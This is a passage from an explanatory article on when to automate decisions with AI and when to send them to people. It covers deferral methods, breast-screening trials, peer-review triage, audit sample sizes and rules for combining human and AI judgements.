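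The adjustment also leaves the person with less to decide. The displayed score already accounts for their first answer, so they can do no better than follow it unless they know something that their stated confidence didn't convey. In the example with 200 statements, a computer that applied the same rule to the person's first answers would get the same 140 right.

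## The case for automating the confident cases

If a person can do no better than accept the AI's answer, the designer might as well let the AI decide directly. Selective automation does this for the cases where the AI is confident.

The argument for automating confident cases is that human review can fix few errors there and may add new ones. Among 100 cases on which the AI is 98% sure, even a perfect reviewer could correct only two errors. A reviewer who catches half of the errors gains one correct decision, and wrongly overriding one of the 98 right answers cancels that gain. At 60% there are 40 errors to catch, so the same reviewer improves accuracy as long as they wrongly override fewer than 20 of the 60 right answers. A reviewer can therefore improve decisions on uncertain cases but worsen them on confident ones, as the fact-checkers did.

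People may also look less carefully when the AI finds nothing, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warns that this can happen to radiologists. It advises them to search the image thoroughly regardless, but if they can't, their checks of the AI's confident negatives will catch fewer errors than their unaided accuracy suggests.

### From rejecting uncertain cases to modelling the person

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the idea of automating only the confident cases to Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects. Under what is now called Chow's rule, each rejected case counts as a fixed fraction c of an error, and the classifier answers only if it is at least 1 − c confident. If c is 0.1, it answers when it is at least 90% sure. The rule minimises errors plus c times the number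 of rejections, and the designer has to estimate only the probability that the classifier is right. Because the calculation leaves out the person who takes over, it in effect treats that person as equally likely to be wrong on every case.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added the person. They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. They trained one neural network to predict where the diagnostic AI would be wrong and another to predict where doctors would be. They then ranked the images by

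doctors' expected error − AI's expected error,

and automated those at the top. The aim was to minimise total errors with a fixed amount of doctors' time, so every automated image freed time for the others. If 90 images get one reading each and the AI takes over 60, each of the remaining 30 can get three. Three doctors who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, are right about 90% of the time by majority vote. (Real doctors tend to find the same images hard, so the gain would usually be smaller.)

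Doctors alone made errors on roughly 5.5% of images and the AI alone on 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Although the AI was better on average, automating everything was not the best policy, because doctors were less likely than the AI to be wrong on about 5% of the images.

Raghu and colleagues assumed that doctors' accuracy depends on the image and on how many doctors read it. Their main analysis left out any effect of showing doctors the AI's answer. They predicted doctors' errors from past disagreement between doctors, a method that misses images that all doctors get wrong in the same way.

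Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who regards an AI's error as much worse than a doctor's. Even this planner might automate some images, because the AI made no errors on the 44% ranked most suitable for automation. Ranking images by the AI's own uncertainty still gave an error-free group of 35%. But after 500 cases without an error, for example, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). The risk may be higher here, because they set the group's boundary by looking at where the errors began.

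### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold treats all cases with the same score alike, even if people are better than the AI at some of them and worse at others. Suppose an AI is 80% sure of each of 200 statements, 100 about sport and 100 about local history, and gets 80 of each right. People get 70 of the sport statements and 95 of the local history statements right. Overall, people are right 82.5% of the time and the AI 80%, so a designer who uses only the score sends all 200 statements to people, who get 165 right. If the AI kept the sport statements and people judged only the local history ones, 80 + 95 = 175 would be right.

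Learning to defer aims to find such differences automatically. Mozannar and Sontag train the system on past cases with three pieces of information: the case itself, the right answer and the expert's decision. They add one option, "pass to the expert", to the AI's list of possible answers. Training raises the probability that the AI assigns to the right answer in each past case. If the expert was also right, it raises the probability of passing too. With y as the right answer, the quantity to minimise for each case is

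−log p(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(pass).

Suppose 70% of cases of one kind are true and 30% are false, and the expert is right on 80% of them. This quantity is smallest when the system gives "true", "false" and "pass" probabilities in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8, or 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The system picks the most probable option, so it passes these cases to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, in general, minimising this quantity leads the system to pass a case exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best rule.

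A designer could reach the same rule by training one model to answer and another to predict the expert's accuracy, then comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag argue that training them together is better when the AI is too simple to do well on every case. In their example, the expert always classifies a larger group correctly, and the AI is needed for a smaller group. The AI can only separate "yes" from "no" with a straight line. If it is trained on all the data, it draws a compromise line that works for neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well, which makes the team more accurate even though the AI is less accurate on its own.

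The method assumes that experts will decide the cases passed to them the way they decided similar cases in the training data, where they did not see the AI's answer. It also needs expert decisions on all kinds of cases, including those the system will later automate. If staff change, the system may have learned the strengths of people who have left. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is one attempt to extend the method to experts who vary.

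### Breast screening: fewer readers for low-risk images

Much of the best field evidence comes from breast screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial, the AI's risk score decided whether an image needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the rule. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level:

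- Scores 1 to 9: one radiologist.
- Score 10: two radiologists.
- The riskiest 1%: also two radiologists, with instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the score for every examination, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

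*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
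| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best test of whether reading fewer images twice led to missed cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This met the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of more than 20%, but did not establish that AI lowered the rate. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI.

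Higher sensitivity does not by itself show that more women benefited, because it rises whether or not the extra cancers found would have caused harm. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11 (82 against 93). If both groups had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light during the follow-up period had screening missed them. Finding them early may have helped many of those women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

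People still read every image in this trial, so it tested concentrating radiologists' effort on high-risk images rather than fully automating the low-risk ones. Gommers says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of the routing from the benefit of the scores and marks that radiologists saw.

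Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If nobody had read the images scored 1 to 9, screening might have missed the other 10–13%. A hospital that wants to leave images unread needs a much lower cut-off.

### Breast screening: images that nobody reads

A Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, went further and counted examinations as normal, without a radiologist reading them, if the AI classed them as low-risk (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Two radiologists read the others with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about six more women without cancer were recalled for each additional cancer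 found.

This is much closer to selective automation than the Swedish trial, and the result is encouraging. But the detection rate could be higher because the AI helped radiologists with the images they did read, even if it missed some cancers in the unread ones. Those cancers would appear later as interval cancers, so judging the policy requires following the women for as long as the Swedish researchers did.

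Verboom and colleagues (2025) used 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018 to test a policy in which the AI could both clear and recall women without a radiologist. The AI gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of how certain it was of that probability. If it was certain, its decision stood; otherwise two radiologists read the image (*Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, The ASCO Post).

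*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations under the hybrid policy, with detection and recall similar to standard double reading. The policy would have missed only one of the cancers found at the original screening, which is shown in Healthcare in Europe. Because the study used old examinations, the AI never sent anybody home. Verboom told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that some women might in future go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but "we're not there yet".

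### Sending people only part of a case

A designer can also divide the work within a single case between an AI and people. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in peer review, where researchers judge whether a paper is good enough to publish. The task is split into ten aspects, such as novelty, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scores all ten, and people are asked about only a few.

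To choose those few, Tan and colleagues estimate the value of asking about each aspect. In the simplest version, this is

(effect on the overall score)² × (variance in human judgements that the AI's scores don't explain).

If the AI always rates clarity two points higher than people do, the designer can subtract two points without asking anyone. But if the AI rates the evidence in nearly every paper at 7, while people's ratings run from 3 to 9, it is worth asking a person. Asking about the aspects on which people and the AI were predicted to disagree most gave clearly worse results, because a large disagreement can be perfectly predictable.

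Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model, the average error was about 0.70 points using the AI's scores alone and 0.481 using human judgements of all ten aspects. Adding human judgements of three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) to the AI's scores reduced the error to 0.475. With the two other AI models, adding these three judgements brought the error within 0.013 points of the error from all ten human judgements. The same three aspects ranked highest for every paper.

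GPT-5-mini's verdicts were too lenient to automate whole decisions with. When Tan and colleagues asked it for a verdict, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Its scores for separate aspects were still useful once a statistical model had corrected for their upward bias.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Tan and colleagues used an AI to extract judgements of each aspect from existing reviews rather than asking reviewers three questions, and those reviews came with the overall scores they were trying to predict. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the average score given by the others, three aspects closed 89–95% of the gap between using the AI alone and using everything, down from 94–98%. We also don't know how much time the method saves, since a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions they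 answer.

The method also never sent questions about ethics to people. At most 3.8% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that people will always judge such aspects, which adds one question per paper and hardly changes the accuracy of the predictions.

### Errors, blame and missing data

One objection to selective automation is that rare but serious errors can go unnoticed among the confident cases. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of earlier research, describes an emergency department where an AI was right about 99.7% of the chest X-rays it cleared of a collapsed lung. But only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them. Clearing everyone without looking would have been right 98.8% of the time. A designer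 who sets a threshold by accuracy alone would probably automate these cases, so designers also need to check how many of the dangerous cases the AI finds.

Tan and colleagues add that an AI's errors are correlated across cases. A tired radiologist may miss a tumour that a colleague would see, while an AI that can't recognise some type of tumour will miss it in every hospital that uses the system.

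It may also be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which looks at whether UK hospitals could let AI report normal X-rays alone, notes that there are no accountability frameworks for errors. A hospital could make a named doctor responsible for the threshold and for monitoring the results. Patients could then hold that doctor accountable, even though nobody had looked at their X-rays.

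Automation also stops the collection of new data on how well people would do on the automated cases, and it can hide the AI's errors. For example, if the AI clears a mammogram that shows cancer, no radiologist reads it and calls for a biopsy, so the cancer may go undetected until the woman has symptoms.

### How many automated cases to audit

The usual reply to these objections is to have people review a random sample of the automated cases. Tan and colleagues recommend such audits for partial review as well. The sample has to be random because cases found through complaints overrepresent errors that someone can notice.

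Suppose the AI is normally wrong on 2% of the cases it decides alone, and the designer wants to know if this rate doubles to 4%. The designer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. A standard approximation for the number of audited cases is

n ≈ (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Errors come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample. The designer audits 425 cases and raises the alarm if 14 or more are wrong. At a 2% error rate, the designer expects 8.5 errors and has a 5% chance of seeing 14 or more. At 4%, the designer expects 17 errors and has an 80% chance of seeing 14 or more. Detecting the doubling 90% of the time would take about 600 cases.

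The number of cases an audit needs hardly depends on how many the AI decides. An audit of 425 cases covers less than half a percent of the decisions at a company that automates 100,000 a month, but over 40% at a clinic that automates 1,000. The clinic may have to spread the audit over several months and accept slower detection.

The rarer an error is, the larger the sample needed to detect a rise in its rate. If the AI misses a cancer in one of every 1,000 mammograms it clears, detecting a doubling of that rate takes roughly 8,500 cleared mammograms.

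These figures assume that auditors always find the right answer. If they catch only 80% of the AI's errors and mark 1% of its correct answers as errors, the apparent error rate rises from 2.6% to 4.2% when the true rate doubles. The approximation then gives about 740 cases instead of 390. Auditors should therefore get more time or better tools than ordinary reviewers, and should record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

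An overall audit can also miss a failure in a small group. If 5% of automated cases are of a new kind and the AI is wrong on 42% of them, the total error rate only doubles. A separate audit of ten cases of that kind, which raises an alarm at two errors, would detect the problem 96% of the time. The designer has to know which groups to check, so it helps to sample extra cases from groups that are new or were rare in the AI's training data.

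## The case for separate judgements combined by a rule

An auditor who records an answer before seeing the AI's can't be swayed by it. A designer could extend this to every case by having a person and an AI judge separately, then combining their judgements into a decision with a fixed rule. The person doesn't have to work out how far to trust the AI, because the rule gives each judgement a weight that the designer can estimate from past cases.

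### Adding log-odds

Suppose true and false statements are equally common. An AI gives a statement a 0.8 probability of being true, and a person who hasn't seen that number gives it 0.3. If both are calibrated, and their judgements are independent given whether the statement is true, the correct way to combine them is to multiply their odds. This gives 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or a probability of 0.63, so the decision is "true".

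Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

combined log-odds = AI's log-odds + person's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate.

Here the total is 1.39 − 0.85 − 0 = 0.54. Subtracting the last term keeps the base rate from being counted twice, since both judgements already include it. If 65.4% of statements were true, as in the fact-checking database, the total would be 1.39 − 0.85 − 0.64 = −0.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.48, so the decision would be "false".

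People who combine the two sources in their heads tend to use different weights. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula of this type to the fact-checkers' answers and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI's log-odds and 1.6 on the person's own, whereas the correct weights for independent sources are 1 each. If true and false statements are equally common, those weights lower the combined probability that the statement is true from 0.63 to 0.44, which changes the answer to "false".

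The person's probabilities need calibrating too. In the first stage of that experiment, 16% of the statements that participants called certainly true were false. A probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so in the formula it would override any AI assessment short of complete certainty. Replacing it with 0.84, the share of those statements that were true, avoids this.

If people answer only yes or no, the designer can use how often they give each answer when a statement is true and when it is false. If someone says "false" to 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones, each "false" from them divides the odds that the statement is true by three. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method of this kind that can learn about the AI from one set of cases and about the person from another. But if the two sets have no cases in common, the designer can't check whether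 the AI's judgements and the person's are independent.

### When the sources overlap

Suppose only 20% of statements of some kind are true, and the person and the AI each give one of them a 0.4 probability of being true. Each has seen evidence that raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3. If they saw different evidence, the combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 16/9, or a probability of 0.64. The right decision is then "true", even though both leaned towards "false".

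But if both relied on the same article, there is only one piece of evidence and the probability is still 0.4. Adding log-odds counts the article twice and gives the answer "true", which is wrong for 60 of every 100 such statements. The rules that Campagner and colleagues study would avoid this error, because they never overturn an answer that both parties share. But they would also keep that answer when two separate pieces of evidence justify overturning it.

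Smaller weights can correct for overlap. In this example, giving each party's evidence half its usual weight brings the probability back to 0.4. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines forecasts from several language models using such weights, learned from past forecasts. Learning weights for a person and an AI requires past cases that both judged separately and whose answers are known, as the theorem of Peng and colleagues implies.

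The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the correct way to combine the two sources and found that assuming independence made little difference. The assumption would have been much worse for the loan specialists, who had no information that their AI lacked.

### Choosing between the answers by confidence

A simpler rule is to use the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's answer otherwise. This requires only that people are more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. It doesn't require their judgements to be independent.

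The drawback is that the rule discards information. If the AI gives a probability of 0.7, which is below the cut-off, and the person gives 0.45, the rule returns "false". Adding their log-odds would give a probability of 0.66 and return "true", because the person's doubt is much weaker than the AI's belief.

The rule also ignores people's judgements on cases where the AI is confident, so the designer doesn't need to collect them. Without those judgements, the procedure is selective automation in which the people judging the remaining cases don't see the AI's score.

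### Google DeepMind's fact-verification study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The task was to say whether each sentence was accurate. The majority verdict of three specially trained raters counted as the right answer for each sentence.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so if 27 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 0.82. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

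The raters were 475 people from Prolific, selected for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They worked without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters' majority verdict replaced the AI's.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise majority of people | 89.3% |
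| The same, with people shown search evidence | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 sentences under the rule. They were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so the rule got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. Still, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

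They then tested whether showing people some of the AI's work would help on those 280 sentences. Separate groups saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none. These figures are for single ratings, not majorities:

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
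| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.) When the screen showed the AI's reasoning and verdicts, people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. Adding its confidence didn't prevent this, and neither did a bonus for accuracy. With only the search results and quotations, people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, though its lead over most of the other forms could have been due to chance.

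The 91.3% comes from a further round in which 264 people saw this evidence. Some had taken part before, and practice may explain much of the improvement. In a later wave, unaided raters were much better than before, and the rule reached 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. Showing people the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate on the 280 sentences (70.0% against 74.1%). The later wave therefore supports hiding the AI's verdict more strongly than it supports showing the evidence.

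### A second person to break ties

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides.

The tree overrules the AI only when two people both contradict it. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other and of the AI, two people who agree are right with probability

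0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The tree therefore beats any AI that is right less than 84.5% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree scores 82.6%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the tree scores 86.8%, so the designer would do better to use the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting rearrests. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, and compared the tree's decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.3.

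The tree did better mostly because people are reluctant to change their minds. When a person initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, the person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. But disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%, so the tree gained more than it lost.

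Part of the advantage comes from using more people. The tree needed a second person in 20–49% of cases, while the advised people worked alone. The tree also did worse than some forms of advice on the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Telling people the AI's verdict and how accurate the AI was beat the tree by 6 points, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing adds little. The study also did not test selective automation, which is harder to beat than advised people.

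### How much a perfect rule could add

Combining judgements doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new ventures in which pooling the best human's predictions with the best language model's gave a worse result than using the model alone. A defender of combining judgements could argue that the pooling method might have given the human too much weight.

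That defence doesn't work against the fact-checking experiment, because Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best possible rule. They fitted a flexible statistical model to predict whether each statement was true, using the AI assessments and the probabilities that participants reported after seeing the score. Choosing the answer that this model rated likelier was 75.3% accurate. Selective automation with the score shown was 74.9% accurate, without using people's reports on the cases where the AI was confident.

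The gain was so small because selective automation was already about as accurate as the model at every level of AI confidence. When the AI was unsure, people who saw its score were as accurate as the model. When the AI was confident, the model was no more accurate than the AI alone, because people's reports were rarely strong enough evidence to change the AI's answer. Even statements that participants called certainly false were true 29% of the time.

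These reports were not separate judgements, and people might have searched harder without the score. In another estimate, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave with the score hidden to measure the quality of people's own evidence, assuming that they worked as hard as those who saw the score. Perfect weighting would then have made people who saw the score 2.2 points more accurate, close to the 2.1 points that the model added. The researchers also estimate that seeing the score only slightly affected the quality of people's own evidence, so fully separate judgements would probably not have changed the result much.

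A combination rule is more useful when people sometimes have decisive evidence against a confident AI and their reports show when they do. Suppose that, among 100 statements with a score of 0.9, people are certain of a contradiction for 6 of the 10 false ones and 2 of the 90 true ones. A rule that overturns the AI only in those eight cases gets 94 right. People who decide for themselves might also overrule the AI on weaker evidence and get only 85 right. Selective automation would then give all 100 statements to the AI and get 90 right.

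### Paying for every judgement

Using people's reports on cases where the AI is confident means having people spend time on those cases. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the score spent about 45 seconds on each statement. Selective automation cut the average to about 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero seconds. For 100,000 statements, the best possible rule would take about 680 more hours of work than selective automation and get about 400 more answers right, or 1.7 hours for each extra correct answer. That could be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses, but hardly for statements about Wikipedia articles.

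The designer can save some of this time without losing accuracy by letting the AI alone decide cases where no report could change the answer.

The confirmation tree requires at least one person for every case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method still cost 28–44% less than a vote among three people on six datasets, and was up to 10 points more accurate.

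### Exaggerated reports

People who know that a formula will combine their report with the AI's may exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving such systems out of their main design. For example, when the person gave a statement a probability of 0.3 and the AI gave it 0.8, the formula answered "true". A person who wants the answer "false" can report 0.1 instead, which lowers the combined probability to 0.31.

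Even someone who wants the right answer may exaggerate their reports, if they are overconfident and think the formula gives them too little weight. The designer can recalibrate the reports, so that a stated 0.1 counts as 0.3, but people who notice may then report 0.01.

Paying people for the accuracy of their own reports, whatever the final decision, gives them a reason to be honest. The fact-checkers' bonus worked this way. Such a bonus may not be enough for a doctor or loan officer who cares more about the outcome than the money, and it can be paid only if the right answer becomes known. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for exaggeration. In the confirmation tree, people who want the answer they believe in to prevail cannot improve its chances by giving a different one.

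## Does the accuracy curve stay the same when the policy changes?

People who exaggerate their reports because a formula will use them are reacting to the policy as well as to the case. Forecasts made from the human accuracy curve assume that people don't react to the policy. Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) while people decided every statement and saw the exact score, then used it to predict accuracy under policies that hide scores or automate some statements. The predictions hold only if accuracy depends on the probability x that a message conveys, and not on anything else about the message or the policy.

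This stability assumption has two parts. First, the format of the AI's confidence must not affect human accuracy, so people must be equally accurate whether they see "0.8" or a green light that conveys the same probability. Second, accuracy must depend only on the average of the assessments behind that probability, not on their spread.

### When the assumption holds

As with unequal errors, accuracy at a score splits into accuracy on true and on false statements: V(x) = xV₁(x) + (1 − x)V₀(x). Two policies that convey the same x can therefore produce different accuracy only if V₁ or V₀ changes. Neither changes if the evidence people find, and the way they combine it with the message, depend on the message only through x. That leaves room for a good deal of human imperfection:

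- People's own evidence can be anything that is independent of the AI's assessment once the truth is fixed.
- People may search less at 0.95 than at 0.6, as long as they search equally hard for every message that conveys 0.95.
- People may give the AI too little weight, as long as they do so consistently.

The assumption fails when people already know part of what the AI knows, though the effect is milder than in the earlier case of someone who knows everything the AI knows. Suppose the screen shows 0.5 for a pool of cases in which half of the AI's assessments are 0.2 and half are 0.8. People have a hunch that matches the AI's leaning 70% of the time but tells them nothing more about the truth. If they follow it, they are right in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. If every assessment were 0.5, they would be right in 50%.

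A designer who relied on V(0.5) would underestimate accuracy on this pool by 12 points, but would still be right to show the exact scores, because people who followed them would be correct 80% of the time. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues show that the spread of assessments can make the accuracy forecasts wrong, but their recommended policy is still the best one, provided that pooling cases never makes people more accurate than showing the exact scores would.

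### The second stage of the experiment

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested the forecasts on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies, in random order. Before each block of eight, participants learned they would work with a different AI fact-checker. The researchers had registered the policies and thresholds on 20 August, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

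The last column below shows what they would have predicted from the accuracy curve of the second-stage participants themselves.

| Policy | Predicted from first stage | Result | Predicted from second-stage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, score shown | 73.5% | 72.3% | – |
| Full review, three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Full review, score hidden | 67.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% |
| Selective automation, score shown | 75.1% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
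| Selective automation, score hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% | 74.4% |

No forecast was off by more than 2 points, but together the errors in the first-stage predictions were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.010). The errors were no longer unusually large when the predictions came from the second-stage curve (p = 0.17).

The close match for selective automation is partly built in, because Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's calibrated accuracy in both the forecast and the result for the statements people didn't judge. When people see the scores, they decide about 45% of statements, so an error of 1 percentage point in predicting their accuracy changes overall accuracy by less than half a point. The three-band and hidden-score policies under full review are harder tests, because people decide every statement and see different numbers from those used to estimate the curve.

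The first miss, on full review with the score shown, is little evidence about the stability assumption, because the policy was the same in both stages. The miss must reflect either chance or some difference in the participants or conditions. Second-stage participants worked slightly faster, at 44.6 seconds per statement compared with 46.8 in the first stage. Switching between policies might have confused them, but those who started with this policy did no better in their first eight statements (72.1%).

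The higher accuracy with hidden scores suggests that the assumption was violated. Agarwal and colleagues think that people also find the AI's confident cases somewhat easier. The forecast uses V(0.654), which is human accuracy on statements about which the AI was fairly unsure, but people with hidden scores also judged easier statements, about which it was more confident. If the AI's information and people's had overlapped completely, hiding the score would not have reduced accuracy, which would have been 73.5%. Actual accuracy was 68.9%, about a quarter of the way from the forecast to 73.5%.

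Prediction errors of this size matter more when a designer compares two policies. Under full review, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that showing the score would add 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. A designer deciding whether to pay for AI assistance would have expected nearly twice the real benefit. They underestimated the gain from switching from full review to selective automation, with the score shown in both, predicting 1.7 points and finding 2.6.

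Every message was a plain probability, so the experiment did not test whether wording matters. A bank that plans to replace its scores with coloured lights should therefore measure accuracy with the lights.

### Showing scores on the remaining cases

Under selective automation, showing people the scores raised accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The forecast from the nearly straight V was close, at 0.3 points. Most of the AI's contribution came from sorting the statements. Once it had handled the high-confidence ones, knowing whether a score was 0.45 or 0.62 seldom helped people answer more accurately.

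Hiding the scores also saved time, because the AI then decided a slightly wider range. People averaged 16 seconds per statement with hidden scores and 20 with visible ones, counting automated statements as zero. For 100,000 statements, showing the scores would take about 110 more hours and, if the 0.2-point gain is real, produce about 200 more correct answers. Showing scores would be more useful in a job where V bends sharply within the range that people decide.

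### Methods that treat human accuracy as fixed

Triage methods such as those of Raghu and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag assume that a person's accuracy on a given case is the same under any policy. Under that assumption, accuracy in the outer two bands of the experiment would be 61% and 74%, as it was when the score was hidden, but people who saw the bands' averages scored 73% and 78%.

A poor forecast doesn't always lead to poor thresholds. Drawing straight lines between people's accuracy in the three bands, measured with scores hidden, gives hand-off thresholds of roughly 0.38 and 0.69. Agarwal and colleagues derived similar thresholds, 0.40 and 0.67, from V for selective automation with hidden scores, so a designer using the older method would have automated nearly the same statements.

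The methods disagree more if the AI may label statements true but never false. If human accuracy is fixed, the designer can consider each statement separately. The upper threshold then stays at about 0.69, well above the 0.58 derived from V. Nobody in the experiment worked under this policy, so the experiment can't show which threshold is better.

### Learning the policy

The median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, while employees may work under one policy for years, and their employer may never explain it to them.

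In the experiment, people who judged the remaining statements without scores were shown that 57% of them were true. Otherwise, they would have had to learn from feedback that the share was lower than the usual 65%. By the same approximation as for audits, telling these two rates apart takes about 200 statements, so people would have learned almost nothing from a block of eight. The results therefore describe people who know the mix of cases they receive.

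Not knowing the new mix would have done little harm here, because people who assumed the usual 65% were also right on about 64% of these statements. It would matter more if the AI could only label statements true. According to the forecasts given earlier, people who didn't know the new mix would then be about 4 points less accurate on the remaining statements.

People might also react to the whole run of cases, for example by tiring when every case is difficult. We can partly check this with the experiment, because statements with scores from 0.33 to 0.69 appeared both under full review and under selective automation. Accuracy under selective automation was 74.9%, against 74.8% predicted from the same participants' curve under full review. This suggests that people judged these statements about equally well under both policies, though a difference of a percentage point or two is still possible.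 Participants judged only eight statements in a row, so we can't tell from this experiment how accuracy would change over eight hours of work.

### When the thing people look for is rare

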